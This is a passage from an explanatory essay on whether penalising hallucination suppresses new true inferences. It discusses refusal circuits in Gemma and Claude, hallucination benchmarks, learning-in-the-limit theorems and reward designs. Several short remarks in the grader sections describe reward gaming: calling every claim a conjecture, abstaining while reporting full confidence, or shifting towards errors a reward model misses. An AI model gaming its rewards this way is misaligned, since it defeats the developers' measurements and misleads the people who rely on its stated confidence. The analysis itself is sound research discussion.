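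To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added the direction for unknown names to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it processed a question. The model then refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also refused one about a famous basketball player. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

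The autoencoders learned these features from the base model, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal to a new response, which is also the most natural reading of Kang and colleagues' experiment with random "I don't know" targets. So at least in these models, training to abstain seems to change mainly how the model uses that signal.

Knowledge and willingness to answer are harder to separate inside the model than in the predictions at the start of this section. Gemma retrieves a fact about a person through attention heads that copy information from the name to the end of the prompt. The feature for unknown names reduced these heads' attention to the name. This feature therefore interferes with recall as well as promoting refusal, so a model that wrongly treats a name as unknown may fail to retrieve a fact it has learned.

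Ferrando and colleagues found separate features in the chat models that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best one in an earlier Gemma model scored 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, so it would miss many errors. They also caution that features for recognising names don't imply other kinds of self-knowledge, and may be specific to recalling facts. For example, a signal that Michael Jordan is familiar doesn't show whether a chain of reasoning about him is sound.

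### A default refusal and half-familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation, traced which features activated which, and tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

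"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default, because features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch them on. Features for known people and topics switch them off. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features related to Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When the model is asked the same question about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and it apologises for not having the information.

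Lindsey and colleagues found that activating the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing those features sometimes made it answer the Jordan question with words that suggest doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

This circuit may explain why the model fabricates answers about half-familiar names. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study of this circuit, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to recall, so it produced a plausible guess based on his field. When the researchers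 strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually refused.

Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues, but one detail differs. Activating the features for unknown names was enough to make Gemma 2 2B refuse a question about a famous player, but not to make Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse one about Michael Jordan. The models and methods differ, so these results need not contradict each other, but they do mean that the circuit isn't a simple switch shared by all models. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by much more than the features normally vary, and take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes.

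Tests of newer models fit the explanation. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about fictitious artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the fictitious items and more likely to hallucinate on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, while an invented one usually leaves none. The trace gives the model a small chance of being right, which is enough to make guessing worthwhile when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

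Testing abstention only on invented names can miss failures, because a model can do well on those and still fabricate details about real people and papers that it has barely encountered. Similarly, Cheang and colleagues' refusal training worked much less well on errors based on false associations.

### How much fabrication remains

The main part of *HalluHard* measures fabrication in longer conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation starts with one of 950 opening questions, and a language model acting as the user generates two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For all topics except coding, a judge built on GPT-5-mini extracts the claims, retrieves the full cited source where possible, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim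 that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

The table gives the average rate over all four subjects, followed by the two kinds of failure for research questions only.

| Model | Average, all subjects | Research: reference fails | Research: content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
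| The same, with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the bad references, but it did much less for claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them. Subtracting reference failures from the total hallucination rate on research questions gives an estimate of how common these claims are. For GPT-5.2, the total fell from 75.3% without search to 52.6% with it, while the estimate only fell from about 47% to 46%, so nearly all the improvement came from better references. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate fell from 45% to 23%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they retrieved, which made it harder to check what a paper said.

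These rates come from a test of whether claims are supported, so some of the claims counted as hallucinations may be true. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on references but 87.9% on content. Every prompt also asked for citations, which pushed the models towards citing something when they might otherwise have abstained.

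Without separate reasoning, the rate was lower in larger and newer models, falling from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for the full-sized GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Greater knowledge probably explains part of this, although OpenAI may also have changed its post-training between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning also tended to produce answers with more references and claims, and so more opportunities for error.

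Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation, and hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations. A model that abstains well on single questions may still build on something it made up earlier.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested somewhat newer models against a reference world model, which Liu and colleagues also use in their definition. On its 12 hardest combinations of task and format, GPT-5.5 with reasoning hallucinated 17.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning 17.8%. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had the lowest rate, 15.5%, so newer models were not always better. The tasks are very different from *HalluHard*'s, so we can't read the lower percentages as progress.

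OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, are lower still, but OpenAI changed them on launch day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later it gave 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance, and it kept changing this metric afterwards. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the earlier version and about a fifth in the later one, but we can't tell from either ratio whether Astra has learned more facts or abstains more often. For that, we would need its correct answers and abstentions on the same questions.

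## The argument that penalising unsupported claims suppresses new truths

A hallucination rate counts the false or unsupported claims that a model makes. It doesn't count the true claims that the model no longer makes, so it could fall while new correct inferences disappeared. The argument that training against fabrication has this effect rests on four premises:

1. The reward follows the checker's verdict.
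2. Checkers reject some true claims because no source confirms them.
3. The model learns to avoid whatever the checker rejects.
4. This avoidance spreads from factual questions to inference.

If all four premises hold, a penalty meant to stop a model from inventing birthdays also removes inferences that nobody has written down. The first three premises are enough when the checker grades those inferences directly. The fourth extends this effect to inferences that the checker does not grade.

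### What checkers reject

The reward follows the checker's verdict almost by definition. Many rewards also include terms for detail or relevance, but these are not designed to offset the reward a true claim loses when the checker wrongly rejects it. The penalty for drifting from the starting model slows both the loss of such claims and the removal of fabrications.

The second premise is true by design of tests that check whether the sources support a claim, but not of tests that only check whether the sources contradict it. These contradiction tests also let through fabrications that the sources don't cover.

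Some checkers need no source. A proof checker is a program that accepts a string only if it encodes a valid proof, whether or not anyone has published the theorem. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, prove that a generator with a proof checker can cover every valuable statement missing from the literature while asserting only valid ones. They also give a case where no generator can do this without the checker.

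Their crude generator outputs everything the checker accepts that hasn't yet appeared, so nearly all of its output can be worthless. A short script written for the paper produced a verified identity that combines the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but whose mathematical content is 1 + 1 = 2. Such output is still true, so it isn't fabrication. Where a program can check the argument itself, a new theorem passes as easily as an old one, and this is the best reply to the claim that checking penalises novelty.

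The reply has limited scope. Proof checkers can verify formal mathematics, and tests do a similar job for programs, but there is no equivalent check for a historian's inference about why a treaty failed. Even a perfect proof checker rejects a true conjecture that comes without a proof.

A checker that accepts some new truths can still discourage a model from stating them. Suppose the checker rejects every false claim but accepts new truths only half the time. If a model assigns a new claim a 95% probability of being true, the probability of approval by its estimate is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. This is below a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, so abstaining has the higher expected reward. The table gives the average reward for stating the claim when abstaining earns 0.

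| Share of new truths the checker passes | Chance of approval | Average reward, t = 0.75 | Average reward, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 80% | 0.76 | +0.04 | −1.40 |
| 50% | 0.475 | −1.10 | −4.25 |

At t = 0.75, the checker must pass more than 79% of new truths for the model to gain by stating this one. At t = 0.9, it must pass about 95%, so a stricter threshold requires a more reliable checker.

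### From rejection to silence

A model can avoid new truths in particular only if it can distinguish them from familiar ones. Suppose it assigns 95% probability to every claim it might make, one true claim in twenty is new, and the checker passes all the familiar truths and half the new ones. If the model can't distinguish the new truths, it estimates the same chance of approval for every claim, about 0.93, and at t = 0.75 it still states them all. If it could predict exactly which new truths the checker would accept, it would withhold only the half that the checker would reject. It withholds all the new truths if it can recognise that a claim is new but can't predict the verdict. This last case is at least plausible, since Gemma 2 has internal features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

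Even with a perfect checker, a model can score best by withholding its inferences. Suppose t = 0.9, so the penalty for an error is 9, and a model has a hundred inferences, each with a 60% chance of being right. Stating one earns 0.6 − 9 × 0.4 = −3 points on average, so the model withholds all hundred, which removes about 40 errors and 60 truths.

The loss comes from the threshold that somebody chose, not from a fault in the checking. At t = 0.5, the same model would state all hundred.

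But the model can also reduce the penalty by checking its inferences and stating only those it accepts. Suppose it accepts 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It then states 54 truths and 4 errors, so 93% of its statements are true, which is above the threshold. Those 58 statements earn 54 − 9 × 4 = 18 points, compared with 0 for silence. The model withholds 6 truths instead of 60, and still leaves out 36 of the 40 errors.

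Under right-or-wrong grading, the model would have no reason to act on its second look, because stating all hundred would score 60 points and leaving out the doubtful ones would score 54. A penalty can therefore encourage a model to check its inferences.

Checking a claim before stating it helps only when more reasoning can settle the claim, as it can for a theorem but not for someone's birthday. The model also has to sample this strategy during training, and it is much more likely to sample "I don't know" than a successful check. A model that is poor at checking its own work may learn to abstain first, which leaves little training pressure to learn anything else.

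### From facts to inference

R-Tuning taught a model to refuse some factual questions, and the model then refused most school maths problems too. This is the clearest sign that avoidance can spread, but R-Tuning trains the model to imitate refusals and uses no penalty. TruthRL, which does penalise errors, caused no such loss, so these results are stronger evidence against training models to imitate refusals than against penalising errors.

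Refusal in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku depends partly on whether a name is familiar, which also gives some reason to doubt that models learn to avoid unsupported claims in general. An inference that joins two well-known lemmas contains only familiar names, so it should not trigger a refusal through this mechanism, but an inference about a little-studied protein might. This is an extrapolation, because the studies of both models traced refusal on factual recall questions.

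Developers can also counter the spread of abstention by adding training problems whose answers a program can verify. The model then loses reward when it abstains on a problem it could solve, which encourages it to keep answering questions of that kind.

### Novelty without error

Some theoretical work examines whether any method could produce new true statements without also producing false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) model this as a game about languages. A language here is an infinite set of strings, which we can think of as all the true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the true one, but not which. An adversary shows it strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in that language eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a string that hasn't appeared yet. It succeeds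 if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the true language.

The learner never has to name the true language. E. M. Gold showed in 1967 that naming it is impossible for some simple lists of candidate languages, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new valid strings is possible for every countable list, meaning any list whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In this setting, a learner can therefore keep producing new strings without making errors forever.

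Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) outline the algorithm in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. The learner looks for candidate languages that fit all the examples so far and arranges some of them in a chain, in which each language contains the next. It outputs a string from the last and smallest language in the chain. After enough examples, the true language enters the chain and stays there. Every language after it in the chain is contained in it, so the learner's outputs are valid even though the learner doesn't identify which language is the true one.

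This caution reduces breadth. The smallest language in the chain may be only a tiny part of the true one, and the learner then leaves out the rest.

#### A family of number sets

A simple family of languages shows how this happens. The strings are the positive whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and for each number s, another contains all except s. So either every number is valid or exactly one isn't.

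Suppose the adversary has shown 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The number 4 may be invalid, or it may not have come up yet. A cautious learner could choose to output only numbers larger than every example so far. If there is an invalid number, the examples will eventually include larger numbers, and after that the learner makes no errors. But it will never output 4, even if 4 is valid.

Kalavasis and colleagues say that a learner has breadth if it can eventually output every valid string it hasn't seen. They prove that if a learner can't name the true language from a list, no generator in a large class can have breadth and also avoid error. According to the paper, most interesting lists are of this kind. The class consists of generators for which some program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, and it includes every model that writes one token at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues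 add that later work removed the restriction to this class for lists that violate a variant of Angluin's condition.

For the number sets, suppose that some learner manages both. The adversary holds back 4 and shows the other numbers in order. These examples fit the set of all numbers except 4, so the learner must eventually rule out 4. The adversary then shows 4, and holds back the smallest number that hasn't yet appeared until the learner rules that one out too. If the adversary continues like this forever, every number appears, so the true language is the set of all numbers. But the learner keeps ruling out valid numbers it hasn't seen, so it doesn't have breadth. A learner that never rules anything out has the opposite fault, because it can always output 4, even if 4 is invalid.

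#### Adding invalid examples

Now the adversary shows every number, valid or not, with a correct label. The learner assumes that all numbers are valid until it sees one labelled "invalid". If that number is 4, it switches to the set of all numbers except 4. From then on it can output every unseen valid number without outputting any invalid ones.

Gold proved that a learner given labelled examples can find the true candidate in any countable list. The learner always guesses the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one disagrees with some label, so the learner eventually discards it. Kalavasis and colleagues use this result to show that a generator can achieve breadth without error when it receives invalid examples as well as valid ones. The chance that it fails falls exponentially with the number of examples. They take this as theoretical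 support for post-training with human feedback.

This is a strong reply to the whole four-premise argument. A learner that sees only true statements has to be cautious about every gap in its examples. If someone also tells it which statements are false, it can fill the remaining gaps with confidence. Penalising falsehoods would then let a model state more new truths.

### Labels that mean "no source"

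The result assumes that the labels correctly identify falsehoods. In the version with random examples, every string must have some chance of appearing, and it must always be labelled "valid" if it belongs to the true language and "invalid" if it doesn't.

Suppose instead that all numbers are valid but the checker rejects 4 because no source lists it. The learner receives the same labels as it would if 4 were invalid, so it settles on the set of all numbers except 4 and never states 4 again, even though 4 is valid. If the checker also rejects 9, no candidate fits all the labels, and Gold's rule cannot produce a guess.

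The impossibility result still applies if the checker's only source is the examples the learner has already seen. An "unsupported" label then means only that the number hasn't appeared in those examples, which the learner could have worked out for itself, so the labels add no information. To restore breadth, a checker needs some information about what is false, which a support test against the training data doesn't provide.

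A few wrong labels may do no lasting harm. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, study how many errors a learner can tolerate under a weaker kind of feedback. The learner sees pairs of strings and is told only that exactly one string in each pair is valid. One of their examples is the family of number sets above, excluding the set of all numbers. If 4 is the invalid number, every correct pair contains 4. For each number, the learner counts the pairs that leave it out. The count for 4 stops growing after the last wrong pair, while the counts for all other numbers keep rising. The learner can therefore identify 4 despite any finite number of wrong pairs.

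If the number of wrong pairs is unlimited, the adversary can make any two candidates indistinguishable, even if errors become extremely rare over time. A checker that always rejects some share of new truths keeps making mistakes throughout training, so it resembles this case more than the one with a finite number of wrong pairs.

The analogy is loose, because the theorem lets an adversary choose the errors. Random mistakes could average out, but mistakes about whatever the sources omit won't, because they are always in the same direction. Li, Jiang and colleagues also treat comparisons that show which item is better, the kind human raters provide, as a different case.

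These theorems describe what is possible given unlimited examples, and are of little use for estimating error rates in real models. Under their definitions, a model makes errors if it can produce even one false string, however improbable. A language model that gives every token some probability can produce any string, so it always has breadth and never avoids error. The distinction between breadth and avoiding error matters only when developers cut off improbable tokens, as they often do.

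### What tolerating errors can buy

Zero error and complete breadth are both strict requirements, and later papers relax them. One way is to measure the share of the true language that a learner outputs over the whole game, rather than what it could output at one moment. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for every countable list of languages, a learner can output half of the true language while making only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more than half, even if it makes more errors, because it gets no credit for strings that the adversary has already shown, and the adversary may show the other half first.

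Panigrahi and colleagues then ask what happens on uncountable lists if the learner may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. On some of these lists, it can succeed only if it keeps making errors, although their share of its outputs may fall to zero. But tolerating errors doesn't always lead to more truths. On another list, a learner can avoid errors in the long run but can never cover more than a negligible share of the language, however many errors it is allowed.

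The results favour caution less when the adversary never shows some of the truths. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) considers learners that never stop making errors but whose error rate falls to zero. They have an advantage over learners that eventually stop making errors only when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the language. They can then use occasional rounds of exploration to find the hidden strings. This is the case that matters for new inferences, because a truth that no source will ever state is a hidden string of this kind.

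*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) gives the strongest formal support for the view that a model has to make errors. Its framework takes into account when the learner outputs each string. The proof uses a sequence of languages, each containing the one before, that approach a limiting language but each make up a vanishing share of it. Any of them could be the true language, so a learner whose error rate falls to zero on each must rarely output strings outside the language its examples suggest. If the limiting language is the true one, that learner covers a negligible share of it. To cover more, it would need an error rate that doesn't fall to zero on some of the smaller languages.

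A verifier changes what these errors are. Li, Han and colleagues divide a generator's outputs into false statements, true but trivial ones, and valuable ones. A proof checker rules out the false ones but can't tell the trivial from the valuable. The generator also sees a literature that records a share α of the valuable statements. For one family of languages, the paper calculates the largest share of valuable statements that the generator can cover:

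| Trivial statements allowed | Best coverage | If the literature records 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | α/2 | 10% |
| Infinitely many | 1 − α/2 | 90% |

The trivial statements can be rare. A schedule that allows about √N of them in the first N outputs is enough, or a thousand in the first million. So a generator still has to explore to reach truths that nobody has recorded, but with a verifier, exploring produces some pointless theorems instead of some false statements.

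This applies to mathematics because a verifier exists there. In subjects without one, exploration produces false statements that the generator cannot filter out before outputting them.

The amount of checking also matters. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) studies a learner that can ask for feedback. If it can ask unlimited questions, it succeeds on some lists where a learner without feedback must fail. Li, Han and colleagues note that a finite number of questions gives the learner no advantage. This is another result about infinite games, so a developer can't use it to decide how many claims to check.

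### Hallucination and creativity

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that creativity and factual accuracy are fundamentally at odds. Part of their evidence is the effect of temperature. Raising this setting flattens the model's probabilities, so it picks improbable words more often. They report that text is accurate but repetitive at low temperatures, and more varied but with more errors at high ones. They also cite a 2024 argument that improvisation requires hallucination, because a model that could write only what its training data directly supports would only recombine patterns it had already seen.

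They express the trade-off as

A + αC = κ

where A measures accuracy, C measures creativity, α is the weight on creativity (not the share of recorded statements above) and κ is the model's total capacity. With κ fixed, C can rise only if A falls. But Mohsin and colleagues posit this equation and don't derive it, so it restates the trade-off without giving a reason to believe it. If training can raise κ, accuracy and creativity can increase together.

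The argument about recombination is mistaken because a claim can follow from the data without being stated in them. A proof of an unpublished theorem is new even if every step is familiar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner also produces new valid strings indefinitely after its last error. It may lose breadth, which is a real drawback but doesn't stop it from producing new strings. Mohsin and colleagues themselves count exploratory outputs as hallucinations only when those outputs introduce factual errors.

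The evidence from temperature is harder to dismiss, since a model that considers unlikely ideas will consider more wrong ones. But a model can explore ideas in its reasoning without asserting them. Its answer can then assert only the ideas that pass a check and present unsettled ones as conjectures.

### Penalising confidence instead of content

If the penalty is for unwarranted confidence, a claim labelled as conjecture can avoid it. "I conjecture that X, but I have no proof" can be an accurate report even if X turns out to be false. Mohsin and colleagues similarly propose that evaluations penalise overconfident errors more than hedged ones.

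RLCR's reward scores an answer together with its stated probability. For the hundred inferences with a 60% chance of being right, a model would score 36 points on average if it stated them all with 60% confidence, 20 if it stated them all as certain, and 0 if it said nothing. It therefore scores highest by stating its actual chance of being right, and readers receive all 60 truths along with 40 errors, each labelled with 60% confidence.

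The same reward limits the damage from a checker that approves only half of new truths. The model that is 95% sure of a new truth learns to state its chance of approval, 47.5%, and receives an average reward of 0.23. It still makes the claim, but understates its confidence by half. If an answer has room for only one claim, however, the model will choose a familiar one with a 90% chance of approval, because the average reward for that is 0.81.

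#### What the grader must be able to do

To avoid penalising labelled conjectures, a grader has to treat the label as part of the claim, as Liu and colleagues require. It also has to work out which claims a hedge covers, because a "perhaps" at the start of a paragraph may not apply to every claim that follows.

The grader must then compare the label with how often such claims prove true. If the label "conjecture" alone removes the penalty, a model can avoid all risk by calling everything a conjecture, including facts it knows. One of Mohsin and colleagues' proposals has a similar weakness. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1 − λ(1 − p) for abstaining, where p is the confidence reported with the abstention and λ scales the penalty for abstaining. The formula doesn't compare p with the outcome, so a model could abstain on every question, report p = 1 and receive full marks.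 The Brier term in RLCR's reward prevents this.

Labelling a conclusion as tentative shouldn't exempt the evidence for it from checking. InstructGPT's defence of eating socks after meditation cited what "some experts believe", which was cautious wording, but the experts were invented. A grader has to separate the evidence in such a sentence from the conclusion and check whether the experts, citations or data exist, even if it doesn't judge the conclusion.

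The hardest requirement is knowing whether enough of the conjectures are true, because an open conjecture has no outcome to compare with the stated confidence. A developer can train the model on settled questions whose answers it can't look up, such as theorems whose proofs it hasn't seen, and hope that its calibration carries over to open questions. This needs testing, because RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to other subjects.

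A grader can avoid part of the problem by checking the stated support instead of the conjecture. If a model writes "this holds for every case up to 1,000, and I don't have a proof", a program can check the thousand cases without knowing whether the general statement is true. The grader can then penalise a false report of the evidence without penalising the conjecture. For a conjecture in history or medicine, the grader would have to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which requires following the argument.

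## What experiments show about novelty after such training

If training against fabrication suppresses new truths, a model should state fewer of them afterwards. Most relevant experiments instead count things that are easier to count, such as distinct phrases or well-written stories.

Four outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose someone asks a model why a bridge collapsed. The model might describe one cause in ten ways, which is varied wording. It might propose ten causes, most of them wrong, which shows original ideas. It might find the cause that investigators have already established, which is a correct answer to a hard problem. It makes a new true claim only if it finds a correct cause that nobody had suggested.

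| Outcome | A typical measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Varied wording | Share of distinct word sequences | Whether the sentences make different claims |
| Original ideas | Techniques absent from human solutions, or ratings of creative writing | Whether the idea works or is true |
| Correct answers to hard problems | Share of problems solved, according to an answer key | Whether the answer is new |
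| New true claims | A check of the argument and a search of the literature | New truths that the model could have stated but didn't |

A model can lose variety in its wording without losing any of the truths it can state. For example, a model that could once paraphrase a theorem in ten ways, and now produces only one of them, can still state the theorem.

### Rewarding good writing only when it is faithful

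In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested whether one training run can make a model both more faithful to its sources and better at creative writing. They first trained a copy of the open model Qwen3-4B as a reward model. It learned from one dataset to mark the parts of a response that a source document doesn't support, and from another to judge which of two pieces of writing is better.

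During reinforcement learning, a fully supported response earns 1 point plus a writing reward. If any part is unsupported, the response gets no writing reward and loses points equal to the unsupported share of its text. An alternative, which Yu and colleagues call a linear mixture, averages the two rewards.

Suppose one response is beautifully written but 5% of its text is unsupported, while another is faithful but so dull that it earns no writing reward. If the writing reward runs from 0 to 1, the linear mixture gives nearly equal scores, 0.475 for the first and 0.5 for the second, whereas HARPO gives −0.05 and 1.

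The training data combined summarisation, question answering and creative writing. The share of creative prompts fell from 95% at the start to 5% at the end. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns are scores from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses.

| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative writing | General prompts |
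|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination penalty only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Linear mixture | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

Training on the hallucination penalty alone lowered the creative-writing score by 43% and the score on general prompts by 53%, so the damage wasn't specific to creativity. That run also contained no creative-writing prompts, and its responses became shorter. The penalty, the missing prompts or the shorter responses could each have lowered the scores, so the result is only weak evidence that such penalties suppress novelty.

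HARPO and the linear mixture, the two methods that also rewarded writing, both raised the creative-writing score well above its starting point. HARPO lowered the share of answers with hallucinations from 3.29% to 1.02% and raised the writing score from 16.95% to 27.54%. The linear mixture did slightly better on both measures, although the difference in hallucinations was only about 3 of 2,556 answers. HARPO did better on summaries and general prompts. So the writing reward and the creative prompts probably protected creative writing, and withholding the reward from unfaithful responses was not needed for this.

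The order of the training data also affected the results. When Yu and colleagues reversed it so that creative prompts came last, the writing score rose to 34.30%, but 9.64% of summaries contained hallucinations, a higher rate than before training. With a constant mixture, the writing score was 23.65% and 4.09% of summaries contained hallucinations.

These figures warrant caution because Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same reward model to train the policy and to judge its hallucinations. On a human-labelled test, this reward model missed about 39% of the summaries that contained hallucinations. A policy can lower its measured hallucination rate by shifting towards the kinds of error the reward model misses. The reward model also learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, which supplied the prompts for the final writing test, so the writing gain may be smaller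 on other prompts.

HARPO measures faithfulness on one set of tasks and creativity on another. It suggests that a model can learn to stay close to a document when summarising it and still write inventively when asked for a story. Neither score measures whether the model can make new correct inferences, which have to be both original and true.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of reducing hallucination without further training. They expected all three to make models less creative.

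- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft, answer them and then revise the draft.
- Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the scores that an early layer and a late layer of the network give to each possible next token. It subtracts the early scores from the late ones, which favours tokens that gain support as the network processes the text.
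- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The experiments measured divergent creativity, psychologists' term for producing varied and unusual ideas, on two tasks. The programming task used 199 competition problems, each with about 30 human solutions. A program's score is the share of its techniques that appear in none of those solutions, so a program with one unusual technique out of five scores 0.2. For stories, the score depends on the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct, so it measures varied wording rather than original ideas.

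The table shows the percentage change in each score compared with the same model without the method. For example, a 12.5% rise would take a score from 0.2 to 0.225.

| Method | Unusual techniques in programs | Varied wording in stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for the Llama models; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
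| DoLa | Mostly between −2.5% and −0.5% | Down to −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for the others |
| Retrieval | Between −5% and +3% | Not tested |

Chain of Verification tended to raise divergent creativity, while DoLa tended to lower it. Retrieval had no consistent effect, perhaps because the researchers retrieved coding tutorials, which had little to do with the stories that framed the competition problems. None of the methods had much effect on convergent creativity, which for programs means passing all the tests while avoiding the forbidden techniques.

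Banerjee and colleagues suggest that DoLa subtracts something creativity depends on. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations to predict whether an output would be creative, and the classifiers trained on early layers predicted this best. Strengthening the five layers most associated with creativity and weakening the five least associated with it raised divergent creativity without lowering convergent creativity.

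These results count against the idea that reducing hallucination must also reduce originality. The result for Chain of Verification fits the earlier argument that a model can reduce its errors by checking its ideas instead of withholding them. But most of the effects are only a few per cent, and a program can score for unusual techniques even if it doesn't work. A technique absent from 30 human solutions may be common elsewhere. Because none of the three methods changes the model's parameters, the experiment can't show what a model learns from being penalised.

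### Less varied summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF. To compare the two methods, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts after each stage. They measured the summaries' variety by counting distinct word sequences, comparing overall meaning, and using a classifier to judge whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another.

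After RLHF, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and overall meaning. A third measure, of logical variety, showed no meaningful difference. This measure comes closest to counting different claims, so the experiment gives no clear sign that RLHF reduced the range of claims.

Less variety can also be an improvement in summarisation, because a post contains a fixed set of facts and 16 accurate summaries of it should largely agree. GPT-4, serving as a simulated human judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the supervised model's, including on news articles, which were not in the training data.

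Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, which Kirk and colleagues regard as evidence of mode collapse, a tendency to produce one kind of output whatever the prompt. The reward model's preferences can't fully explain this, because selecting summaries by reward alone didn't make them more alike. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward, the results varied across posts at least as much in wording and meaning as the supervised model's usual summaries.

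A larger β, the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, should in theory preserve more of that model's variety. When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the summaries got worse, as expected, but also less varied. They could not explain the loss of variety and called for more research.

The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety in initial experiments on following general instructions. They suspect that their measures don't suit long responses, so this may not be evidence that variety survived. The reward in these experiments came from people's overall preferences, so the results concern RLHF as a whole, and we can't attribute the narrowing to penalties on fabrication.

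### Raters who prefer familiar text

Human comparisons can narrow a model's output even when raters judge correctness perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and predictable. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise

where r_true is how good the response really is and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model gives it. If α is above zero, raters favour more probable text among equally good responses.

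To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters found the more probable response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

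π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true/β)

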